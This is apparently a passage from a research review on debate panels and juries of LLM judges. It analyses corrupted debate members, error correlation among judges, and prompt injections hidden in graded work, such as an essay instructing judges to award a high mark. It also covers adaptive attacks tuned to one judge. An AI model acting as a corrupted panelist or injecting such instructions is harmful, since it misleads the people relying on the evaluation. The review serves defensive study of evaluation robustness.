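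However, these figures count the outsider as an honest member. In the last column, the Llama row therefore covers one copy of Llama and one of gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger model that is probably less likely to give up a correct answer. The row also covers a different set of questions there, those that both models first answered correctly. Some of the fall from 30.8% to 6.1% may come from these changes in the members and questions counted.

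The accuracy figures show that the remaining copy of Llama did benefit. After the first exchange, the honest members averaged 76.3% with the outsider and 40.6% without it. Even if the outsider was right every time, the copy of Llama must have been right at least about 53% of the time. The same calculation does not show whether GPT-4.1 benefited, since the averages with and without the outsider were 80.7% and 74.8% in mathematics, and 70.2% and 69.1% in science.

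A corrupted copy of GPT-4.1 did little overall harm in mathematics, even without an outsider on the panel. Compared with the clean panel, 78 of the honest members' final answers changed from right to wrong, and 78 changed from wrong to right. The corrupted copy stuck to one answer, which sometimes kept honest members from giving up a correct answer of their own.

The attacker in these experiments was fairly weak. It followed fixed instructions and did not learn from earlier debates, and its errors were in mathematics and science, where the other members could check them. In a panel of GPT-4.1 copies, the researchers varied its arguments from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. Flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 10.0% with no clear trend, over a hundred problems per version. The quality of an argument may matter little, or none of these arguments may have been good enough to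 matter. None of the mixed panels faced a trained insider like the one Ju and colleagues built.

### How likely corruption must be before mixing stops helping

A developer who adds an outsider may not know whether it is honest. Suppose it is corrupted with probability q. Let U be the harmful-revision rate in the uniform panel, H the rate with an honest outsider and C the rate with a corrupted one. The expected rate with the outsider is

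(1 − q)H + qC.

This is lower than U when q(C − H) is less than U − H. Nilayam and colleagues call U − H the bonus from an honest outsider and C − U the penalty from a corrupted one. Because C − H is the sum of the two, the break-even probability is

q* = bonus / (bonus + penalty).

For Llama 70B, this is 53.9 / (53.9 + 0.9), or about 98%. By this measure, adding the outsider is worthwhile even if it is almost certainly corrupted. The same formula can be applied to final accuracy, where the bonus is the gain from an honest outsider and the penalty is the loss from a corrupted one.

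| Honest members | Bonus and penalty in harmful revisions | Break-even | Bonus and penalty in final accuracy | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.9 and 0.9 | 98% | 29.3 and 20.0 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.8 and 2.1 | 88% | 6.6 and 0.3 | 96% |
| Llama 1B | 9.1 and 2.8 | 76% | 3.6 and 6.9 | 34% |

If the outsider has a 90% chance of being corrupted, adding it to the Llama 70B panel still looks better by the first measure. But adding it would lower the honest members' expected final accuracy from 42% to about 27%.

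The break-even probability based on the harmful-revision rate is so high partly because that rate was already 89.1% in the uniform panel. The rate could rise by only 10.9 points, so the break-even probability could not have fallen below 83% however much damage the attacker did. The rate also covers only the first exchange. The honest members' accuracy was 34.2% after that exchange and fell to 21.8% by the end of the debate.

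The accuracy figures are less certain than they look, especially for GPT-4.1, where the penalty is only 0.3 points. The panels also started from slightly different accuracies, and measuring each panel's change from its own first answers gives break-even probabilities of 61%, 87% and 28%. Nilayam and colleagues add that the threshold should be lower for a developer who considers losing a correct answer worse than missing a correction. The formula assumes that the uniform panel has no risk of corruption.

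Even with these corrections, a developer using Llama 70B should prefer the mixed panel to the uniform one unless the outsider is more likely than not to be corrupted. This does not show that the benefit comes from mixing families.

### Strength or difference

Alone, Llama 70B solves 44.2% of the hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 solves 75.9% and gpt-oss-120b solves 80.2%. On the school problems, Llama 1B scores 37.7% and Gemma 2B scores 61.0%. The outsider was therefore stronger than the honest members in all three main comparisons, and it may have helped simply because it was more accurate.

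To separate the effects of strength and family, a control experiment could add a model from another family, no stronger than the honest members, to one panel and a stronger model from the honest members' own family to another. The model from the other family should still help if the benefit comes from the difference in family. If the benefit comes from strength, the stronger model from the same family should help as much as an equally strong one from another family.

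Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran most of this control in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*. They compared nine pairings of honest members and outsiders on the two kinds of mathematics problem. In the next table, the outsider's lead is its solo accuracy minus that of an honest member, in percentage points. The gain is the change in the honest members' accuracy during the first exchange, minus the same change in a uniform panel. The last two columns show the share of initially correct answers that honest members lost in that exchange.

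| Honest members | Outsider | Outsider's lead | Gain with honest outsider | Correct answers lost, uniform panel | Correct answers lost, corrupted outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 7B | −9.7 | +1.0 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | −4.8 | +0.6 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | −3.5 | −0.1 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | +4.8 | 8.8% | 10.2% |
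| GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b | +4.3 | +4.8 | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | +4.8 | +3.6 | 0.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen 72B | gpt-oss-120b | +14.7 | +11.1 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 1B | Gemma 2B | +23.3 | +5.0 | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Llama 70B | gpt-oss-120b | +36.0 | +28.2 | 8.8% | 30.9% |

Weaker outsiders raised accuracy by an average of half a point, and stronger ones by 9.6 points. This pattern is clearest in the two pairs of models that the researchers tested both ways round. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points when Gemini 2.5 Flash joined two copies of GPT-4.1, but it did not rise when GPT-4.1 joined two copies of Gemini. The two models are equally different in both cases, so difference alone cannot explain the result.

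A stronger outsider also helps only if the other members adopt its correct answers. Nilayam and colleagues define reception as the chance that an honest member with a wrong answer switches to the right one after the first exchange, when the outsider started with the right answer. Reception was 71% for Llama 70B but only 18% for Llama 1B, which explains why the small model gained so little from a much stronger outsider. Across the nine pairings, the gain was close to the outsider's lead multiplied by reception, with the lead counted as zero when the outsider was weaker.

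The researchers acknowledge that this fit is partly built in, since reception and the gain both come from the same first-exchange answers. A better test kept two copies of Qwen 7B and changed the outsider. With Gemma 3 12B, which had a lead of 9.1 points, the Qwen copies gained 7.9 points. With gpt-oss-120b, which had a lead of 21.5 points, they gained 16.9 points, compared with the 15.1 points the formula had predicted using the reception measured with Gemma. Reception was about the same with both outsiders.

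The researchers also paired the copies of Qwen 7B with a stronger model from the same family, Qwen 72B. Its lead of 7.1 points was almost as large as Gemma's, but it produced a gain of only 3.4 points, less than half of Gemma's. Nilayam and colleagues see no clear effect of model family, because the uncertainty ranges for reception overlap. But in about 11% of all cases, a copy of Qwen 7B started with a wrong answer and could learn from Qwen 72B, which started with the right one. With Gemma, the figure was 16.5%. This suggests that a model from another family has some added value because it knows more of what Qwen 7B does not, although this is only one comparison and Gemma was slightly stronger.

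### A weaker outsider as a defence

The most direct way to test whether mixing model families protects a panel from a corrupted member is to include a weaker model from another family, because any benefit cannot then be due to that model's greater strength. Nilayam and colleagues tried this with 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require a model to combine several facts. The main model was Gemma 3 12B, and the model from another family was Qwen 7B, which was 10.8 points less accurate.

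With no corrupted member, the honest outsider, Qwen, raised the Gemma members' accuracy by 1.2 points in the first exchange, well within the margin of error. When Qwen was right and a Gemma member was wrong, the Gemma member switched to the right answer 62.5% of the time. But Qwen also led Gemma members away from correct answers, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The researchers then took a panel with one corrupted Gemma and two honest ones, and replaced an honest Gemma with an honest Qwen. After the first exchange, the remaining honest Gemma did 5 points better than in the panel without Qwen. By the last round, it did 3 points worse, a difference within the margin of error. These figures come from a single run, but they give little support to the idea that adding a weaker model from another family protects a panel through a whole debate.

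### Members that follow a strong outsider

A strong model from another family can correct the other debaters' mistakes, but the same influence makes it dangerous if it is corrupted. When gpt-oss-120b joined copies of Qwen 7B, the copies ended the debate 21.4 points above a uniform panel if it was honest and 6.2 points below if it was corrupted. In the first exchange, the copies abandoned only 6% of their correct answers when the corrupted model was wrong, so most of the harm built up later.

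Weaker corrupted models from another family did little damage at first but more as the debate went on. On MuSiQue, a corrupted Qwen 7B had no clear effect on the Gemma members after one exchange, but by the end it had left them 4.5 points below the uniform panel. A corrupted copy of Gemma did more harm, leaving the other members 9.5 points below, so a persuasive attacker can also come from the same family.

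The outsider's strength does not fully explain the damage either. Across the nine pairings in the table, all three Llama models lost at least a quarter of their correct answers to a corrupted outsider, while no other model lost more than about a tenth. The contrast was largest with gpt-oss-120b as the outsider: Llama 70B lost 30.9% of its correct answers and Qwen 72B lost 2.3%. Qwen 72B still gained 11.1 points when the same outsider was honest. At least in the first exchange, then, a model can accept a strong outsider's valid corrections and reject most of its false ones.

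The large effects for Llama 70B in the first study are an extreme case, because Llama was much weaker than the outsider and unusually easy to mislead. A developer may gain more by choosing honest members for how well they resist a corrupted one than by choosing them for variety, though these results don't show whether Qwen 72B would still resist over several rounds.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) placed one saboteur in teams playing Lost at Sea, an exercise in ranking items by their value to shipwreck survivors. The teams' results hardly suffered, even though the saboteur knew the worst possible ranking. The researchers suggest that the teams compromised between rankings, which diluted the saboteur's influence but also stopped them from making full use of an expert. Compromise is easier on a ranking than on a mathematics problem, so the same protection may not carry over to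 mathematics.

### When a strong outsider is available

If the outsider is much stronger than the other members, the developer could ask only the outsider. With Llama 70B and an honest gpt-oss-120b, the panel's majority was right at most 72.8% of the time, compared with about 80% for gpt-oss-120b alone. Across nine pairings with a stronger outsider, Nilayam and colleagues found that the models in a debate read and wrote 41 to 87 times as much text in total as the outsider did to give a single answer.

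If a corrupted gpt-oss-120b is always wrong when asked alone, and the honest members' final accuracy is a fair estimate of the panel's, then asking gpt-oss-120b alone is best when its chance of corruption is below about 29%. The mixed debate is best between 29% and 59%, and the uniform Llama panel is best above 59%. For most developers, the mixed Llama panel would be the wrong choice, even though it beats the uniform one.

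The GPT-4.1 panel's results are more favorable to mixing. Its honest members ended at 81% with an honest gpt-oss-120b, about the same as gpt-oss-120b alone, and at 75% with a corrupted one. In the corrupted case, the panel's majority vote would score somewhat below 75%, because both honest members must be right when the outsider is wrong. Still, when the members are similarly strong, the debate reduces accuracy only a little if everyone is honest and limits the damage if the outsider is corrupted.

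Larger comparisons without attackers also find that the members' strength matters more than the number of families. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that mixed debates only occasionally beat the best uniform panel. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small open models. Among the three-model teams, average accuracy was 93.7% when all members were strong, 87.0% when all were of medium strength and 75.6% when all were weak. After accounting for members' strength, it found no further benefit from including more families.

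Mixed teams corrected themselves more often than uniform teams, overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities compared with 42.9%. This could be because a strong member was first outvoted by two weak ones and then won them over. However, some teams of weak and middling models also beat their best member by 10 points or more, which they could not have done just by copying that member.

But these gains did not require a debate. Ferreira and colleagues compared each three-model debate with a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models, so both methods used the same number of responses. The vote was right 89.4% of the time and the debate 88.4%. Voting also did better than debate where mixed teams improved most on their best member. Models that answer separately can't persuade each other, but how much a vote gains from mixing families depends on how often those families make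 the same mistakes.

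## Nine judges from seven families and how often they err together

Kohli measured how often nine judges from seven families make the same mistakes when no attacker is present. Two judges came from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and two from Meta (Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout). The other five came from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

The judges worked on language inference, using three question sets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as the right answer. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each set, split equally among items with low, moderate and high disagreement between people.

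### From shared errors to effective votes

On MNLI, the judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, averaging 32.5%. If two average judges erred independently, both would be wrong on about 11% of items. But the mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which means both were wrong on about 19%. So when one judge was wrong, the other was also wrong about 59% of the time.

To convert this correlation into a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Count each judge's error on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and call the variance of this number v. For n independent judges, the variance of their average error is v / n. For k judges whose errors have a mean correlation of φ, it is

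v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k,

because each judge's errors also vary together with those of the other k − 1. The effective number of votes is the n that makes the two variances equal:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of votes is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. It would be 9 if the errors were uncorrelated and 1 if all the judges always erred together. As the number of judges grows, it approaches 1 / 0.391, so no panel with this correlation can exceed about 2.6 effective votes. Panels of five drawn from the nine judges already averaged 1.96.

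This limit also holds for larger panels. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave items from the same three sets to 32 models and obtained 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes.

The formula describes how much the judges' average error varies, not how accurate their majority is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that an effective number does not predict the majority's accuracy or mean that a few judges could replace the whole panel.

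### What the vote gained

Kohli therefore also compared the majority's accuracy with that of the best single judge and of a simulated panel whose judges voted independently. Each simulated judge made each kind of error, such as mistaking a neutral item for a contradiction, as often as its real counterpart did, with separate rates for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot.

| Question set | Effective votes | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
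|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The panel beat its best judge only on MNLI, by a margin small enough to depend on how Kohli broke ties. On all three sets it scored 8 to 22 points below what Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent voters.

Comparing the vote with the best single judge sets a demanding standard, because a developer can identify that judge only by testing the judges on items with known answers. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A judge picked at random would have been right 67.5% of the time on MNLI, so a developer who hadn't tested the judges would still have gained 4.5 points by voting. Verga and colleagues reported a favourable result for juries, but they compared them with a large judge that wasn't on the jury, so their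 result doesn't conflict with this one.

All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. The nine judges chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. On half of the 51 items that all nine got wrong, the judges mostly chose "contradiction" where people did not.

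In six of nine cases, removing one judge made the panel more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors often matched those of Claude and GPT-4o.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the shortfall. Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, scored 70.7% on MNLI, worse than a plain majority. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on other items with known answers scored 72.2%. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to the simulated panel on any task. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors resemble the others', did better on some tasks but lowered the score on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated judges, but testing three methods shows only that the obvious remedies fail.

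### Whether ambiguous items explain the result

Many of these items have no clear answer. Of the 51 that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the people chose the label counted as correct, and on average 35% of people agreed with the panel's wrong answer. Some of the shared errors are therefore defensible readings rather than the result of a defect the judges have in common.

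Kohli first replies that ambiguity should affect people too. By the same formula, a panel of people would have 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, 1.6 to 2.7 times as many as the models. But these figures come from a simulation that drew ten labels per item at random from the hundred human labels and treated the people as interchangeable. People also make random slips, which lower the correlation between voters without making any of them more accurate, so part of the human advantage may be noise.

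Li and colleagues avoided the problem by not counting minority readings as errors. They compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did. The 32 models together reproduced the human shares about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A second measure, of how varied the models' departures from the human shares were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The number depends on what a developer wants from the panel, but it is far below 32 by every measure.

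The second reply is that difficulty alone does not seem to explain the correlation. If it did, the correlation should survive when each judge's errors move to other items that people found about equally contentious. Kohli shuffled the errors this way 10,000 times, and the mean correlation fell to 0.060. No shuffle reached the observed 0.391. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. In simulations with finer levels of human disagreement, difficulty explained 13.5% of the shortfall on MNLI and up to about a third on other tasks.

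These controls measure difficulty by how much people disagreed, so they don't account for items that are clear to people but hard for language models. This hardly matters for a developer, because a difficulty that affects only models is a shared weakness that a vote among models cannot fix.

The third reply comes from RewardBench, a task with fixed right answers in which a judge picks the better of two chatbot responses. On 1,000 of its items, the error correlation was 0.44 and the panel had 1.99 effective votes. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, the best judge 95.5% and the simulated independent panel 99.5%. Ambiguity does not easily explain this result, although the shortfall was much smaller than on MNLI.

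Changing the judges' instructions did not help either. On MNLI, rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the panel with 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective votes to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

### What a judge's family adds

In Kohli's panel, the two OpenAI judges had an error correlation of 0.437 on MNLI and the two Meta judges 0.435. Pairs from different families averaged 0.389, only slightly less. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families: Claude with Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude (0.588) and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). The lowest correlation the paper mentions, 0.161, was between Gemini and Llama 4 Scout. A panel of the most accurate judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average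 of 2.09 for all panels of seven drawn from the nine.

Two same-family pairs are too few to measure the effect of family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has far more such pairs. It analyses the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and those of 349 open models to about 12,000 questions from another leaderboard, run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, so some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than the models.

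Kim and colleagues then estimated what predicts this agreement. On Helm, it was 2.2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 13.5 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture 7.6, while the same difference in accuracy added 5.0. Accurate models thus tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

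*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest benefit from mixing families. Its judges decided whether the text of a product listing supported a claim about the product, such as its colour. Seven models from seven families each used three differently worded prompts, making 21 judges. The error correlation was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models, and the panel had 2.6 effective votes.

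This panel did beat its best member, with 95.2% accuracy against 92.1%. Three judges from three families averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. Kohli's panel had almost as many effective votes on AlphaNLI but scored below its best judge, so the effective number of votes evidently does not determine whether a panel beats its best member.

However, the test favoured the panel. On 89% of the products, the majority agreed with the label the data generator had assigned, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label as correct without review. When an expert checked 400 of these cases, 3.0% of the labels were wrong. Correcting for such errors would lower the panel's score by about two points and might raise or lower the best judge's score, so the size of the panel's lead is uncertain.

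Hossain and colleagues tested newer judges on 400 pairs of replies from the second version of RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56, so together they had only 1.41 effective votes. The researchers also tested three Gemini models. The next table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

| | What counts as one family | Correlation within families | Correlation across families |
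|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | Two models from one developer | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | One model with three prompts | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | Three Gemini models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The gap is large only when "family" means the same model with different prompts. Among different models, sharing a developer made little difference to how often they erred together in these tests.

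A difference in strength lowered the correlation much more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3% with far fewer effective votes. The leading models were much less accurate on 300 comparisons from another set, PKU-SafeRLHF. The mixed panel did best there, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the panel of three.

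The high correlations among leading models may partly reflect mistakes in the reference labels. Kohli avoided the second version of RewardBench because language models had helped to produce some of its labels. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, three judges answer all of those items correctly, and their errors on the other items are independent. If each judge scores 92% against the labels, their measured error correlation would be about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label noise barely changed the correlation among their ten open-model judges, but those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so a few wrong labels made up a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

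Nobody has established why different models share errors. Reinforcement learning on preference data is one possible cause, but when Hossain and colleagues trained three open models this way, the correlation among the resulting judges fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and decision models, another kind of judge. It lists possible causes, including shared training data, overly literal reading and unstated conventions among the human raters, but its data cannot distinguish between them.

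### Diversity, or just weaker members

A developer might try to choose a panel by measuring how often its members disagree. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, by a different Kim (2026), tested this idea by forming every possible panel of two, three or four from 30 models and examining whether five measures of diversity predicted how much a panel's vote improved on its best member. The models answered exam questions from MMLU-Pro, and the analysis used the 356 on which software could read every model's answer.

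Of the 4,060 panels of three, 9.98% beat their best member. This slightly understates the value of voting, because the best member was whichever happened to score highest on the same questions. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the share rose to 18.71%.

At first sight, diversity seemed to hurt, since panels that disagreed more gained less from voting. The reason is that disagreement also reflects weakness. For any two models,

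average error rate = share of questions both get wrong + half the share that only one gets wrong.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of the questions. If both are wrong on 15%, exactly one is wrong on 10%, and if both are wrong on 5%, exactly one is wrong on 30%. At a fixed accuracy, models that disagree more in this way share fewer errors, which helps a vote. But a weak model also disagrees with a strong one because it is wrong more often, so a developer who chooses members by a raw measure of diversity can end up with weak ones.

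Kim therefore compared panels after adjusting for the accuracy of their best and average members. The link between disagreement and the gain from voting then changed from −0.67 to +0.29, but this positive link depended on the method of adjustment and on which models took part. Only the measure of shared errors kept a consistent direction. Panels whose members were more often wrong on the same questions gained less from voting, with a correlation of −0.43. The correlation ranged from −0.18 to −0.57 across the checks and was weakest on hard questions, where a developer would most want help.

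Li and colleagues show that choosing members better can still improve a panel. For panels of five or seven, they started with the most accurate models and replaced at most two of them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because they removed strong models that largely repeated each other. The researchers chose and scored these panels on the same items, so a panel chosen this way might gain less on new items.

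*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models of similar strength gave more similar answers than models from the same developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

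Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to correlated errors. The models' unequal strength probably contributed too. Their scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%, yet each model had one vote. The majority vote scored almost ten points above the average model but below each of the four best.

The researchers also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they conclude that the models collectively knew the answers. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

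### From honest errors to attacks

None of these panels faced an attack, but the results give two reasons to expect that a single attack could defeat several judges together. First, if all the judges already misjudge a certain kind of answer, an attacker who controls what they read may only need to submit answers of that kind. A unanimous verdict would then make the result look more reliable than it is. Second, whatever leads models to make the same mistakes without an attack, such as overlapping training data, may also make them respond alike to hostile text.

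The second reason is only a conjecture, because an error correlation describes the particular judges and items it was measured on. For Kohli's nine judges, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across four ordinary tasks, and hostile text differs from those tasks much more than they differ from each other. Misreading a sentence is a failure of understanding, while obeying an instruction hidden in a document depends largely on how the developer trained the model to treat such instructions. Two models may therefore both obey a hidden instruction even if their other errors are unrelated, or respond to it differently even if they misread the same sentences.

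An attack can raise the effective number of votes while making the panel less accurate. Suppose five judges all err on the same 10 of 100 items. Their error correlation is 1, they have one effective vote, and the majority is right on 90 items. If an attack then makes three of the judges err on the same 20 other items, the mean correlation falls to 0.71 and the effective number of votes rises to 1.3, but the majority is right on only 70 items. Hossain and colleagues also report that when errors are concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

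The small open models added the most independent votes to a panel of leading models, but a model that differs from the rest because it is weaker may also be easier to attack. Relying on honest errors alone is therefore risky. To test for this weakness, a developer would have to show every judge the same hostile text and record which ones it fools.

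## One injected instruction read by a whole committee of judges

A student who knows that language models will grade an essay can add a hidden instruction to award it a high mark. If a jury of five models, which researchers often call a committee, grades the essay, all five read the same instruction. This is a shared-input attack, and it succeeds only if it changes the combined mark. Anyone whose work a model assesses could try this, such as a programmer submitting code or a company entering its chatbot in a ranking.

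### From a small model to larger judges

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) showed in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* that an attacker does not need access to the judge. With full access to FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters, they found short phrases that raised the scores it gave to almost any text. They then added the same phrases to texts that Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 were scoring.

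On FlanT5-xl itself, the average score for the overall quality of a chatbot's replies rose from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5. How well the phrases transferred depended on what the judges were scoring. All the judges were highly vulnerable when scoring how well a reply continued the conversation, but the more powerful ones resisted better when scoring overall quality. Results for summaries were mixed. Raina and colleagues did not test a jury, but if one phrase pushes every judge towards the top mark, averaging their marks will not remove the effect.

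The attack was much weaker when FlanT5-xl compared two texts instead of scoring one. The attacked text's average chance of winning rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparisons are harder to attack because the attack phrase has to work against any rival text. Having judges compare texts may therefore protect a developer more than adding judges.

### The arithmetic for five judges

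Suppose a hidden instruction fools each of five judges with probability p. If the judges fail independently, the probability that it fools at least three of them is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The table compares this with judges that always fail together, where the jury does exactly as badly as one judge.

| How often the text fools each judge | Majority of five, independent failures | Majority of five, always failing together |
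|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 30% |
| 45% | 41% | 45% |
| 60% | 68% | 60% |
| 70% | 84% | 70% |

Independent failures help the developer only if the text fools each judge less than half the time. Above that point they help the attacker.

### Five judges tested alone

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) measured how often injections fooled single judges and juries. The single judges were three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) and two commercial ones that newer models have long since replaced (GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus). The four tasks were predicting which answers people prefer, assessing replies to search queries, comparing chatbots and reviewing code. Each task had 50 items, so they tried each attack 200 times against each judge.

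An attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed the verdict in a comparison. Three of the four attacks used fixed text. The fourth adapted its text to a particular judge by observing that judge's responses in up to 1,000 calls.

| Judge | Simplest attack: success | Simplest attack: verdict changed | Adaptive attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 29.1% | 73.8% |
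| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 41.2% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 18.5% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 16.9% | 42.9% |

The two commercial models resisted better, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against them more than 40% of the time. The adaptive attack also succeeded more often when judges predicted people's preferences (69% of attempts) than when they reviewed code (52%).

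These figures probably overstate what the author of a judged text could achieve. In some tests, the attacker tampered with the judge's instructions, which a student or programmer cannot normally do. The adaptive attack succeeded 68.5% of the time in those tests and 53.2% when the hostile text was in the work under review. The average for the five judges in the table is 58.6%, between the two, so the table probably mixes both kinds of test.

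### The same attacks on juries

Maloyan and Namiot then tried the attacks on juries made up of different models, which decided verdicts by majority vote and scores by the median. The fixed attacks succeeded 15% to 23% of the time against five judges and 10% to 16% of the time against seven. The adaptive attack succeeded 26.8% of the time against five judges and 19.3% against seven.

The paper describes this as a reduction of 20 to 47 percentage points compared with individual models. The reduction depends heavily on which model a developer would otherwise use. Against the adaptive attack, five judges did 47 points better than Gemma 3 4B, the weakest judge, but only 16 points better than Claude 3 Opus, the strongest. Seven judges did 24 points better than Claude. A developer who already uses the most robust judge gains much less than the paper's range suggests, and pays for five or seven models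 instead of one.

The voting rule may also explain part of the advantage of seven judges over five. A jury could reach a decision only if at least 60% of its members agreed, so an attacker would need three votes out of five but five out of seven, since four out of seven is only 57%. If the researchers counted an undecided jury as a failed attack, some of the improvement came from this stricter threshold. An attacker could still cause trouble by leaving the jury undecided, because somebody would then have to review the case.

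### What the follow-up adds

Maloyan's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, revisits these results. It contains no new jury experiments but reports that the adaptive attack succeeded against three judges 39.4% of the time. That rate is 3.5 points lower than against Claude 3 Opus alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

The thesis also reports wider margins of error for the same measurements. For seven judges, the margin is 5.5 points either way instead of 2.5, about as expected from 200 attempts. With margins this wide, the 7.5-point difference between five and seven judges could be due to chance.

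More importantly, the thesis softens the 2025 paper's claim that juries with mixed architectures were significantly more robust than juries that shared one. It calls this finding preliminary and says a separate study is needed to measure the effect. The experiments therefore show that some mixed juries resisted these attacks fairly well, but they don't give a firm estimate of how much the mixing contributed.

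The thesis ranks juries above text filters as a defence, but its comparison understates how well the filters work. In the 2025 paper, 42.1% of adaptive attacks got past three filters used together. The thesis lists this as an attack success rate, next to the 26.8% for five judges, but an attack that gets past the filters still has to fool the judge. If the two events are independent, the filters would reduce the attack success rate to 0.421 × 0.738, or 31%, for Gemma 3 4B and to 18% for Claude 3 Opus. These estimates are close to the results for five and seven judges, and filters cost much less to run.

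### One judge as the target

The adaptive attack was most likely tuned to one judge and then shown to the others. The thesis defines it as a search against a single target model, and attributes the juries' resistance to such text working only partially on other models. Neither work describes an attack tuned to a jury's combined verdict or identifies the models in each jury.

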